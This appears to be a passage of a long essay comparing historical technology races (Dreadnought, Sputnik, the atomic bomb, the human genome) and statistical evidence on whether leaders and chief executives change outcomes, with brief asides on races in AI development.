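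The yard gained some of that speed by delaying work on other ships. William White, a former chief designer for the navy, complained that the yard could have met the schedule only by using parts already bought for other ships. Britain had begun two battleships of the older Lord Nelson type before Dreadnought, but they did not enter service until 1908.

Fisher preferred battlecruisers to battleships. They had a battleship's guns but less armour, and a speed of 25 knots. In a paper of May 1904 he argued that torpedoes and submarines could now sink any battleship, and asked "what is the use of Battleships as we have hitherto known them?" The 1905 budget provided for four battlecruisers (the navy built three) and only one battleship.

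Ross suggests that Fisher rushed the battleship because he could do so at the Portsmouth yard, which he knew well, whereas the first battlecruiser, Invincible, was a private firm's design. A fast battleship would also convince sceptics that turbines worked. Fisher hoped that battlecruisers would replace battleships, but bringing Dreadnought forward strengthened the battleship's position. In January 1906 his own committee recommended that all the next large ships be battleships of the same type, and Dreadnought was already famous by the time the first battlecruiser was ready for trials in the autumn of 1908.

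### Germany's response

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1905 | Britain begins Dreadnought |
| June 1906 | A German law adds six large cruisers to the planned fleet |
| December 1906 | Dreadnought enters service; the US begins the South Carolina |
| July 1907 | Germany begins the Nassau, its first battleship of the new type |
| Early 1908 | A German law raises the building rate to four large ships a year |
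| March–July 1909 | Britain decides to build eight in one year |
| October 1909 | The Nassau enters service |
| January–March 1910 | The first two American ships and the Satsuma enter service |

At first Dreadnought slowed Germany down. Tirpitz's yards began no new battleship between August 1905 and July 1907 while his designers worked out how to match it. Bigger ships also needed bigger docks and a wider canal between the Baltic and the North Sea. Ross thinks Fisher may have hoped to stun his rivals into this kind of hesitation. Fisher's secrecy also helped at least once, though White thought it pointless to hide so large a ship from professionals. The Germans badly underestimated the guns of the Invincible class and built a cruiser, the Blücher, that was no match for it.

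Tirpitz then decided to follow. His laws specified how many ships Germany would have and when it would replace them, but not how large the replacements could be. According to Weapons and Warfare, this allowed Germany to replace eight coastal defence ships of 3,500 tons with dreadnoughts of more than 22,000. Each Nassau-class ship cost about 37 million marks, compared with about 25 million for the previous class. Going from three of the older ships a year to four of the new ones would nearly double the annual bill, from 75 million marks to 148 million. The whole naval budget rose from 259 million marks in 1906 to 419 million in 1909.

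Dreadnought explains the price of these ships better than it explains their number. The six cruisers in the 1906 law were ones that parliament had refused Tirpitz in 1900, and in November 1905, before Dreadnought was launched, he set out his aim of building three large ships a year indefinitely. Dreadnought more likely influenced the addition of a fourth ship a year, a move that Seligmann and Epkenhans (2024), in *Obstacles, Success, and Risks*, describe as surprising. The 1908 law achieved it by retiring battleships after 20 years instead of 25, which was easier to justify once everybody regarded the old ones as obsolete. But under the same law, the rate dropped to two a year in 1912.

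### The scare of 1909

In the autumn of 1908, Tirpitz promised shipyards the contracts for two battleships before the Reichstag had voted the money. British intelligence heard of the early orders, and the Admiralty concluded that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding. In March 1909, Britain's navy minister, Reginald McKenna, told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The opposition leader, Arthur Balfour, spoke of 21 or more.

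The cabinet was split. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill wanted to build four ships that year and the Admiralty wanted six, while the opposition campaigned with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The government, which had ordered two the year before, ordered four and then confirmed another four in July. Germany had nine such ships by the spring of 1912.

1914-1918-online, an encyclopaedia of the First World War, dates when the naval race "came into focus" to the German bill of 1908 and this scare, two years or more after Dreadnought. The ship still contributed to the panic, because it had restarted the count of battleships from zero. When each side had dozens of battleships, four hidden ones would have mattered little. But in early 1909 Britain had only a handful of the new type in service and Germany had none, so four more could appear to decide who ruled the North Sea.

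### The argument over Britain's lead

Critics have long accused Fisher of throwing away an enormous advantage. As Sandhaus summarizes their case, Dreadnought made all earlier battleships obsolete, which eliminated Britain's lead and gave Germany the opportunity to build a more serious challenger. The historian John Brooks made a more careful version of the argument in 2007. According to Ross, Brooks points out that the Admiralty had traditionally avoided radical innovations because British yards could outbuild any foreign country that introduced one. Brooks thinks Britain could safely have kept improving its older type, which would have delayed the next round of the race.

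Arthur Marder, whose history of the period was the standard account for decades, thought that the change was coming anyway and that Germany was already the main threat. On this view, Fisher was right to go first. The dates give both sides some support. If Britain had waited until the Americans began the South Carolina in December 1906 and then taken the usual two years to build its reply, it would have finished in December 1908, more than a year before the first American ship was ready. So Brooks is probably right that waiting was safe.

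But not waiting did less damage than the critics suggest. By October 1909, when Germany completed its first dreadnought, Britain had seven ships of the new kind, including three battlecruisers. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 29, according to 1914-1918-online, and Germany had about 18. The older battleships also kept some of their value. Dreadnought had a big advantage because it could fire eight heavy guns to one side and they could fire only four, but two of them still roughly equalled it in heavy guns. Navy General Board argues that Fisher's publicity did much to create the sharp division into "before" and "after" Dreadnought, and that he saw the ship's main advantage as value for money.

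A second dispute is over Fisher's aims. Since the 1980s, Jon Sumida, Charles Fairbanks and Nicholas Lambert have argued that he mainly wanted to save money and protect trade routes, and that he preferred battlecruisers and submarines to a battleship race with Germany. Lambert explains away contrary documents as smokescreens, and revisionists also say that the Admiralty destroyed key papers. Seligmann, in *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory*, objects that this method lets them dismiss any evidence against them. Only 2 per cent of the Admiralty's registered files survive, but its registers still list the lost ones, so anyone who alleges a cover-up should be able to name the missing files. Seligmann also notes that Fisher stationed his newest battleships facing the North Sea, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he considered them useless there.

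What would have happened without Dreadnought depends on whether Fisher was still in office. If he was, his own Invincible class would probably have taken its place, putting all-big-gun ships to sea in 1908, about two years later. Without Fisher, Ross thinks the Admiralty would have come under pressure to order more Lord Nelsons. The American ships might then have been first, in January 1910, unless Britain had reacted while they were under construction. Fisher's decision therefore brought the new type forward by two to three years. Germany, which had paused and then needed over two years to build the Nassau, might have had its own first ship only about a year later than it did.

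### False alarms before Sputnik

The space race began with mistakes about what the other side was doing. *Sputnik remembered* (Siddiqi, 2017) describes how American newspapers and the CIA took a Soviet article as evidence of a race to launch a satellite. The Soviet Union had no such plan, but worry about one contributed to President Eisenhower's announcement on 29 July 1955 that the US would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme planned for 1957–58. Siddiqi's earlier *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year* explains that historians outside the Soviet Union could do little more than guess at its side of the story until the state dissolved in 1991.

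Sergei Korolev was then building the R-7, the first intercontinental missile, which the Soviet government had ordered in May 1954. The R-7 had to carry a very heavy nuclear warhead, so it could also lift a much heavier satellite than any rocket the Americans had ready. Korolev and his colleague Mikhail Tikhonravov had wanted to launch a satellite for years. The American announcement gave Korolev an argument for doing so, and he wrote to the government almost immediately. Discover reports that the Soviet Union announced its own plan on 3 August, five days after Eisenhower's. A decree of 30 January 1956 authorised Object D, a large scientific satellite, according to Zak, who writes on the history of Soviet spaceflight.

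Korolev raised a false alarm too, telling his government in January 1957 that the Americans had tried and failed to launch a satellite. The launch, in September 1956, was a US Army test of the Jupiter-C rocket and had nothing to do with a satellite. Object D was running late, so Korolev proposed first launching something much simpler, an 84-kilogram metal sphere with a radio transmitter. The Space Review reports that he had permission by February, on condition that the R-7 missile first flew successfully once or twice. It failed repeatedly that summer before succeeding in August and September, and Sputnik was launched on 4 October 1957.

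Korolev's substitution decided which country reached orbit first. Object D did not reach orbit until May 1958, as Sputnik 3. Vanguard, the American satellite programme, put its first satellite into orbit on 17 March 1958. If Korolev had waited for the better satellite and the American schedule had stayed the same, the United States would have been first by about two months.

Eisenhower's choices mattered at least as much. In 1955 his administration chose Vanguard, a new rocket with little military history, over an Army proposal that used existing missiles. It wanted a peaceful scientific satellite to establish the right to fly over other countries, which would later protect American spy satellites. The Army's Jupiter-C rocket climbed more than 1,000 kilometres in September 1956 and could probably have put a small satellite in orbit if the Army had been allowed to add a working final stage.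 The government let the Army try in November 1957, and the team put a satellite in orbit 84 days later.

### Eisenhower and the public

Few people in Moscow expected Sputnik to cause a sensation. Its designers didn't at first consider it a major accomplishment, LAist (2007) reports, and a history published by NASA describes the Kremlin's first reaction as casual. Officials began to boast only when they saw the rest of the world's response. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then asked for another launch, and on 3 November Sputnik 2 carried a dog into orbit. In that sense, American alarm encouraged the Soviet Union to put more effort into space.

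On 9 October, Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik had not raised his worries about national security by "one iota". He had seen photographs of Soviet bases from the U-2 spy plane, which he couldn't mention, and Sputnik had established the right of satellites to fly over other countries, which suited him. But newspapers described a national humiliation. Lyndon Johnson opened Senate hearings in November, and on 6 December the first Vanguard rocket carrying a satellite exploded on its launch pad in front of the press.

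| American response | Date | Days after Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| First American satellite, Explorer 1 | 31 January 1958 | 119 |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), for military research | 7 February 1958 | 126 |
| Act creating the space agency, NASA | 29 July 1958 | 298 |
| National Defense Education Act | 2 September 1958 | 333 |

Much of this built on earlier work. NASA took over an aeronautics agency founded in 1915, including its laboratories and staff. Carl Elliott and Lister Hill, the education act's main sponsors in Congress, had wanted federal aid for students before Sputnik and now presented it as a defence measure. The act provided around $1 billion over several years for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and languages. ARPA is harder to trace to earlier plans. Eisenhower set it up partly to stop the armed services from running separate space programmes.

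Eisenhower tried to keep the rest of the US response to Sputnik small. In November 1957 an advisory panel, the Gaither committee, recommended spending about $44 billion extra over five years on missiles and shelters, and he rejected most of it. Congress gave NASA more money each year, but the largest increases came after he left office.

| Fiscal year | Money voted for NASA |
|---|---|
| 1959 | $0.33 billion |
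| 1960 | $0.52 billion |
| 1961 | $0.96 billion |
| 1962 | $1.8 billion |
| 1963 | $3.7 billion |
| 1964 | $5.1 billion |

NASA's funding tripled in the two years to 1961 and grew fivefold in the next three. On 12 April 1961, Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and six weeks later President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a landing on the Moon. The historian Erik Conway, quoted in Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race*, traces both NASA and the Moon landings to a misconception about Sputnik. That account fits NASA's creation well, but the Moon programme also depended on Gagarin's flight and a new president who wanted a contest the United States could win. Kennedy's predecessor, Eisenhower, had made no commitment in his final budget to send people into space beyond the first small capsules.

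### The missile gap

Sputnik also convinced many Americans that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. The Soviets had announced a successful test of the R-7 missile in August 1957, but the test attracted far less attention than the satellite an R-7 launched six weeks later. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many missiles the Soviets would build.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers expected |
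|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 at first, by mid-1959 at the latest, and perhaps 500 two or three years later |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 in place |

Even the last of these estimates was too high. The Soviet Union had four operational launch pads for the R-7 at Plesetsk, and its test site in Kazakhstan could have added one or two. The United States had several dozen Atlas missiles by then. The early estimates described what Soviet factories could build if they tried, and Khrushchev encouraged American fears by boasting that they were turning out missiles like sausages. But the R-7 was too large and took too long to fuel to make a good weapon, so he had decided to wait for a better one. Photographs from American spy satellites, which first returned film in August 1960, helped to settle the question.

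Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. After the estimate of September 1961, his administration knew that any gap favoured the United States, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Britain similarly completed all eight of its battleships after 1909, although the German fleet it had feared did not appear on time. Both governments had signed contracts and made promises that remained in place after the evidence for them was gone. Kennedy also had other reasons to want missiles, including the armed services' demands, so the false estimates can't explain all 1,000.

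### Timing and scale

Dreadnought affected timing more than Sputnik did. It put the new type of battleship to sea two to three years early, while Sputnik went up about five months before the Americans would otherwise have launched their first satellite. According to NASA's history, the United States and the Soviet Union had been spurring each other on for several years before Sputnik.

Sputnik expanded the American effort much more than Dreadnought expanded the German one. Germany had already fixed the size of its fleet by law in 1900. Dreadnought mainly raised the price of each ship by about half, though Germany also added one extra ship a year between 1908 and 1911. The United States created a space agency within a year of Sputnik and was giving it $5 billion a year by 1964, though Gagarin and Kennedy share responsibility for most of that sum.

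One reason for the difference may be how much more each rival could spend. The German Empire was already borrowing heavily when Dreadnought appeared, and its parties couldn't agree on new taxes, so Tirpitz had little room to expand beyond his plan. Eisenhower had been holding American spending well below what the country could afford and what Congress was willing to approve.

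## People who started or hurried earlier races: the atomic bomb and the human genome

Fisher and Korolev worked for governments that were already building battleships and missiles, while Leo Szilard and Craig Venter tried to speed up a technology from outside government. Szilard, a refugee physicist with no official post, urged the United States in 1939 to look into atomic bombs before Germany built one. Venter, a biologist, joined a new company in 1998 to sequence the human genome before a public project could. Venter and the public project were in a real race, but the German bomb project that Szilard feared never grew beyond research.

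### From Einstein's letter to Roosevelt's approval

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, he feared Germany would use the idea for a weapon. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. The economist Alexander Sachs took it to Roosevelt on 11 October, according to a history by the US Department of Energy. Einstein believed the German government was supporting uranium research, and he wanted the American government to do the same, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

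Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, who ran the government's standards laboratory. The committee's first grant was $6,000. The Manhattan Project, which eventually built the bomb, cost nearly $2 billion.

Most physicists then thought that a bomb would need tons of uranium, far too much for an aircraft to carry. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, calculated that 1 to 10 kilograms of pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, might be enough. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, but an aircraft could carry that too. The British government asked a group of scientists, the MAUD committee, to investigate. In July 1941 the committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943.

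The committee sent its findings to Briggs and heard nothing. Mark Oliphant, the Australian physicist who headed the Birmingham department, flew to the United States in late August and found that Briggs had locked the papers in his safe. Oliphant lobbied other physicists, including Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley. Lawrence took the case to James Conant, who advised the government on military research and had wanted to shelve uranium work until after the war. Conant changed his mind in September. "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first," he said, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014). On 9 October Conant's superior, Vannevar Bush, got Roosevelt's approval for a much larger effort.

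| Intervention | Immediate result | Time it probably saved |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter, August 1939 | A committee and $6,000 | A few months of reactor research at most |
| Frisch–Peierls memorandum, March 1940 | The MAUD committee | Up to a year |
| MAUD report, July 1941 | Roosevelt's approval in October | Several months, or possibly much longer |
| Oliphant's visit, from August 1941 | Lawrence's and Conant's support | About five weeks, perhaps more |

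These estimates are rough, and they overlap because the memorandum led to the report, which Oliphant was promoting. Einstein's letter is the most famous of the four but probably did the least. It may even have done some harm, since the chairman of the resulting committee held up the British findings.

Frisch and Peierls were replaceable, but not immediately. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, was working on the same problem in Liverpool and later said he had realised by the spring of 1941 that a bomb was inevitable. Oliphant's visit probably mattered less than the story of the safe suggests. Bush had already seen a summary of a draft MAUD report in July, and the British delivered the official version on 3 October, about five weeks after Oliphant arrived.

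The British report itself is harder to replace. The Nuclear Museum calls it the proof that Bush and Conant had been waiting for. An American scientific panel reported on uranium research in May and July 1941 without recommending a bomb programme. It recommended one only in November, after the British had reported. Pressure was also building independently of the British. According to OSTI, an office of the Department of Energy, Germany's victories in 1940 had convinced many American scientists that the work had to go faster. But war could also have hurt the project, because Conant's first instinct was to assign scarce scientists to weapons that would certainly be ready in time.

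A delay of a few months in 1941 could have postponed the atomic bomb by years, because the war was nearly over by the time the bomb was ready. The United States dropped the first bomb on 6 August 1945 and planned to invade Japan on 1 November. If the project had run three months late, the bomb would not have been ready before the invasion, and if Japan had surrendered anyway, Congress might have lost interest in paying for one.

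### A race against a small research project

Belfield (2022) argues in *Are you really in a race?* that Szilard and his colleagues were racing against nobody. Germany decided against a full-scale bomb project in June 1942. Its physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the same materials and workers. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* says only that the decision came by the end of 1942, and adds that German research continued but never became a large industrial programme.

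The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942, two months after the German decision. If the Allies had known of that decision, they could have reconsidered before spending most of the money. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that the British had good evidence that summer. An informant at a Norwegian plant told them that the plant was sending its heavy water, which some reactors need, to just two German addresses, one of them a physics institute. The article infers from this that the work was still experimental. But a spy could have drawn the same conclusion about the Americans, who were building their first reactor at the University of Chicago.

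Preston (2017) writes that the Allies learned only shortly before Germany surrendered in May 1945 that there was no threat from a German bomb. The decisive evidence came in November 1944, when an American intelligence team in Strasbourg found the papers of a leading German physicist. The papers showed that the German programme was about as far along as the American one had been years earlier. The Allies tested their first bomb eight months after the find.

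Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the bomb, left at the end of 1944 because Germany had no bomb to deter. Belfield quotes the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, who says that Rotblat was the only scientist to resign for this reason and that officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why. In IEER's *Always the Target*, Rotblat says the scientists had never worried that Japan would get the bomb. But by the time Germany dropped out of the race, they had spent years on the work, the war with Japan was still going on, and the first large reactor for making plutonium was running. Rotblat also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Russians. If he remembered correctly, Groves already saw the Soviet Union as a rival before the scientists learned that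 Germany had no bomb.

Belfield thinks that without the scientists' advocacy the bomb might have come about a decade later. Britain's own programme, which began in January 1947 and tested a bomb in October 1952, offers a rough check. If the first country to build a bomb had followed that schedule, the bomb would have come seven years later than it did. But Britain already knew that a bomb would work, and many of its scientists had been at Los Alamos, so if a country had started from nothing, the delay might well have been the full decade. This assumes that nobody would have launched a big project during the war, which is plausible but far from certain.

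The American project also alarmed the Soviet Union, which was not yet racing to build a bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission, correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. His letter helped to restart Soviet research. Belfield recommends watching today for researchers who "go dark" in the same way.

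### Whether the fear was reasonable

Belfield's main lesson is that people should be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they join a sprint. By "sprint" he means a project as intense as the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year. His other examples are the missile gap of the late 1950s and the Soviet biological weapons programme. After signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because it assumed the Americans were cheating, though President Nixon had shut the American programme down.

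A reader of the essay replied that Belfield was judging the scientists with hindsight. The scientists knew that German chemists had discovered fission and that Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists in the world, was working for the Nazis. If they had instead underestimated the German program, Hitler might have had the only atomic bombs.

How confident they needed to be that Germany had a serious bomb project depended on how bad each mistake would have been. Suppose the chance of such a project was p, losing to it would have done damage L, and building a bomb that turned out to be unnecessary would have done damage C. If building first would have prevented L, it was the better choice whenever pL was greater than (1 − p)C. If a Nazi monopoly was nine times as bad as an unnecessary bomb, any chance of a German project above 10 per cent was enough to justify building one. Waiting for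 90 per cent confidence made sense only if an unnecessary bomb was at least nine times as bad as a Nazi monopoly.

The reply is therefore convincing for 1941, and Belfield himself writes that the scientists were arguably right given what they knew. His rule fits better when a hurried project could itself cause a catastrophe, as with the case he has in mind, a sprint to build human-level AI before anyone knows how to make it safe. In that case C might well be as large as L.

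The argument for racing also weakened over time. In 1939 the Americans spent a few thousand dollars as insurance against a German bomb. By 1943 they were building whole towns for the project, and the probability of a German bomb had fallen without their knowing it. Another reader suggested that the lesson should be to keep checking that a race is still on. That seems the better rule, since it would have allowed the scientists to start and still given them a reason to stop, but it would have worked only if Groves had shared what he learned and let people act on it.

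A third reader objected that Belfield had mostly picked cases in which people overestimated a rival. American intelligence also underestimated one, expecting the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build its first bomb when it took four years. Belfield answered that he was offering a cautionary tale and made no claim about which mistake is more common. A similar article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) accepts that some sprints are justified and calls for vigorous intelligence gathering on what rivals can do and what they intend.

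### Venter and the public genome project

Both sides in the genome race published their deadlines, so neither needed spies to learn the other's schedule. The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 with 15 years and about $3 billion to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. The American government paid for most of it, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for about a third of the sequencing. By the spring of 1998, the project had finished only a few per cent of the sequence.

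That May, Venter announced that a new company, later named Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years for a tenth of the money. Perkin-Elmer, whose Applied Biosystems division made the leading sequencing machines, funded the company. The public project first mapped large pieces of DNA and then sequenced them one at a time. Venter proposed to skip the map, break the whole genome into millions of random fragments and have a computer fit them together.

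| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1990 | The public project begins, with 2005 as its target |
| May 1998 | Venter announces a target of 2001 |
| September 1998 | The public project moves its target to the end of 2003 and adds a rough draft for the end of 2001 |
| March 1999 | It moves the draft forward to the spring of 2000 |
| June 2000 | Both sides announce drafts at the White House |
| April 2003 | The public project declares the genome complete |

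The public genome project finished about 29 months before its original deadline of September 2005. The original plan did not include a draft, but in September 1998 the project set a date for one, and it completed the draft 18 months before that date.

### Venter or the machines

Much of this gain came from better machines. The new sequencers passed DNA through thin tubes called capillaries instead of slabs of gel, and a robot loaded the samples. Venter and his colleagues estimated that a technician would spend 15 minutes a day on one, compared with eight hours for the same work on the older model. Applied Biosystems sold the machines to both sides, and a competitor also sold capillary sequencers, so the public laboratories would have bought them even without Venter's challenge.

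Venter may have been replaceable. Perkin-Elmer's executives had approached him with the idea. If he had refused, they would still have had a new machine to sell and a reason to find another scientist to demonstrate it.

Two leaders of the public project had also wanted to go faster years earlier. In late 1994, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who ran two of its largest laboratories, proposed finishing a slightly less accurate genome by 2001, but they failed to persuade enough of their colleagues. Within a week of Venter's announcement, the Wellcome Trust more than doubled its funding for Sulston's laboratory. Sulston had asked for more money before he knew of Venter's plan, but the announcement helped get his request approved. Many government responses to AI launches were likewise proposed before the launches that helped get them approved.

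The rough draft of the genome is the best evidence of Venter's own effect. From early 1999, the public laboratories raised their coverage of the genome from about 10 per cent to more than 90 per cent in roughly 15 months. They needed the new machines to do it, but competition, rather than the machines, can explain why they covered the whole genome roughly before finishing it properly. The public scientists feared that Celera would patent genes or control access to the sequence if it sequenced the genome first.

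Venter's effect on the finished genome was smaller. The project finished 29 months ahead of its 2005 target, but he shouldn't get credit for all of that unless it would otherwise have missed the target. The machines would have saved some of the time anyway, and work on the draft took staff away from finishing. He might reasonably get credit for about a year, though six months or two years is also possible.

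### Rough drafts and private data

The hurry affected quality. The public draft of 2000 had about 150,000 gaps, while the 2003 version had fewer than 400. In 2001 the public project's scientists estimated that people have 30,000 to 40,000 genes, and in 2004 they lowered the estimate to between 20,000 and 25,000. Although the 2003 version was called complete, it lacked about 8 per cent of the DNA, in repetitive stretches that other scientists finished reading only in 2022.

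Scientists also disputed whether Celera had matched the public project. Since 1996, the public laboratories had released new sequence within 24 hours, and Celera fed that data into its own assembly. Sulston, Waterston and their colleague Eric Lander argued in 2002 that Celera's published genome therefore didn't prove that its method worked on its own. Celera's scientists rejected this, but they had access to the public project's results while keeping their own private. Gan's model of AI development predicts the same problem for a company that publishes its results when its rivals don't.

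Celera made some of the genome available sooner, but it sold access to its database and limited how much of it academics could download free. In work published in 2013, the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that were in the public domain from the start. She found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on its genes by 20 to 30 per cent, even though the restrictions lasted two years at most.

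### Races among structural biologists

A single race can't show how competition usually affects the speed and quality of research. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied thousands of smaller races in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records when a team collected its data and when it submitted the result. The archive also scores each structure on objective measures, such as how well the model fits the experimental data.

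The economists Hill and Stein looked at 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had deposited before. For each, they predicted how often other scientists would cite the result, using only facts known in advance, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were over 60 per cent more likely to be in a race than proteins at the 10th. They counted a race only if the losing team had already submitted its structure when the winner's came out.

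Promising proteins might be harder to solve well. Larger proteins usually are harder, but allowing for size reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth. For a stronger test, Hill and Stein used structural-genomics groups, which governments and other funders pay to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories, so they have less reason to fear a rival. If difficulty were the whole explanation, their promising proteins should show the same difference in quality.

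| Comparison | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Promising and unpromising proteins in ordinary laboratories | About 2.5 months faster | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same difference, less the pattern in structural-genomics groups | Over 4 months faster | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Survey of structural biologists: rival likely or unlikely | 11 months planned instead of 17 | 3.4 per cent lower on an index of planned checks |

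Ordinary laboratories hurried their work on promising proteins, while structural-genomics groups took slightly longer on them. This makes competition the most likely cause of the haste, though the dates don't include the time teams spend growing crystals, which is often the slowest part of the work.

Hurrying can also delay the result that people need. In Hill and Stein's example, a careful team needs a year to produce a good structure. If a rushed team instead publishes a poorer one after six months, a second team has to grow new crystals and work for a full year to reach the same quality, so the good structure arrives six months later than it would have from the careful team. About 35 per cent of the ordinary laboratories' structures fell short of the resolution that drug designers need. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971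 on improving rushed structures. The genome project wasted less, because the teams that closed the gaps could reuse most of the draft.

Losing one of these races is less disastrous than the competitors' haste suggests. Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023) found that teams that came second were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, although their papers got less attention.

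The survey in the last row of the table tests the effect of believing in a rival, whether or not one exists. Hill and Stein asked some structural biologists to imagine that another team was almost certainly doing similar work, and others to imagine that this was unlikely. Those who imagined a likely rival planned to finish six months sooner. Researchers in other fields, from ecology to optics, also planned to work faster. The answers describe intentions, and only about one in ten of the structural biologists replied. But they fit the behaviour of the scientists who hurried to beat Heisenberg, and of Altman when he heard a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot.

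## Whether leaders and inventors can be replaced: the statistical evidence

Perkin-Elmer could probably have found another biologist if Craig Venter had turned it down in 1998, but nobody can test how the genome race would have gone without him. Economists instead study many cases of the sudden loss of a leading figure to find out whether countries, companies and fields of research usually change course afterward.

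### Deaths in office

The simplest test compares leaders' records. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) reports that China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 per cent a year after he died in 1976. Mao's policies probably explain much of the difference. In general, though, such comparisons prove little, because results also affect who stays in charge. American voters are more likely to re-elect a president in a boom, and coups are rarer when growth is high, so a lucky leader lasts longer and looks more capable. Among hundreds of leaders, some will also have excellent records by chance.

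Jones and Olken looked at leaders who died in office from natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy. They left out assassinations, which economic trouble might provoke. Their data cover 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and include 57 usable deaths. For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before it with the five years after, and tested whether growth rose or fell by an unusually large amount for that country.

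On average, the squared changes were 1.31 times as large as chance would produce. The size of the leaders' effect follows from

effect = s × √((J − 1) / (T(1 − ρ))),

where s is the usual yearly fluctuation in growth (about 6 percentage points), J is the ratio of 1.31, T is five years and ρ is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. If successive leaders are unrelated, ρ is zero, and a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. If ρ is 0.5, the same data imply about 2.1 points. When successors closely resemble their predecessors, growth barely changes after a death, so this kind of test can find nothing even if leaders matter a great deal.

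Jones and Olken found the effect in autocracies, where it was about 2.1 points with ρ at zero, but detected none in democracies. It was strongest among autocrats who were not constrained by parties or a legislature. Growth did not systematically rise or fall after a leader's death, so some leaders had been helping their economies and others harming them.

A leader's sudden death might disrupt a country whoever takes over, but Jones and Olken's results generally held up when they skipped another year or two after each death. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, reached a similar answer without relying on deaths. They measured how well changes in growth matched leaders' actual terms between 1876 and 2010, then repeated the measurement after shuffling the order of leaders within each country, keeping the lengths of their terms. The real terms accounted for 27.5 per cent of the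 variation in growth, compared with an average of 24.4 per cent for the shuffled ones. Only three of 1,000 shuffles accounted for more than the real order. The implied effect on growth was again about 1.5 percentage points a year, though there was little sign of an effect in countries that were always democracies.

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, disagree about democracies, finding that leaders' effects vary at least as much there as in autocracies. They also estimated each leader's contribution to growth and found that few were statistically significant, though leaders can matter in general even when researchers cannot identify which ones did.

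### Chief executives: skill or luck

In *Managing with Style* (2003), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed roughly 500 managers who had worked for at least two large American companies. If a manager buys up rivals at one company and then at the next, the habit is probably the manager's own. Accounting for who the managers were explained about five percentage points more of the variation in return on assets. But a board that wants acquisitions may hire someone known for making them, so the pattern may reflect the board's wishes rather than the manager's influence. In 2013, Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce studied chief executives who left for reasons such as death or illness, and found that company policies changed no more than usual afterwards.

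Management scholars have long argued about the "CEO effect", the share of variation in profitability associated with who was chief executive, after allowing for the year, the industry and the company. In 2014, Markus Fitza estimated it at 17.7 per cent for American companies. When he replaced every profit figure with a random number, the same method still produced an effect of 13.3 per cent. He concluded that only 4 to 5 per cent was clearly distinguishable from chance. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated his test on 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies.

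| Estimate of the CEO effect | Real profits | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, Fitza's method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| The same, with a penalty for each extra variable | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Fitza's method estimates a separate effect for each chief executive, and each extra estimate fits a little of the noise. Quigley and Graffin had 2,228 more chief executives than companies, and 20,348 yearly results. Dividing the first number by the second gives 11 per cent, the same effect they found in random data. But subtracting all of that from the real result overcorrects, because real profits also differ systematically between companies and industries, which leaves less noise to fit. The multilevel model avoids most of the problem by estimating how widely chief executives' effects are spread, instead of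 fitting each one freely.

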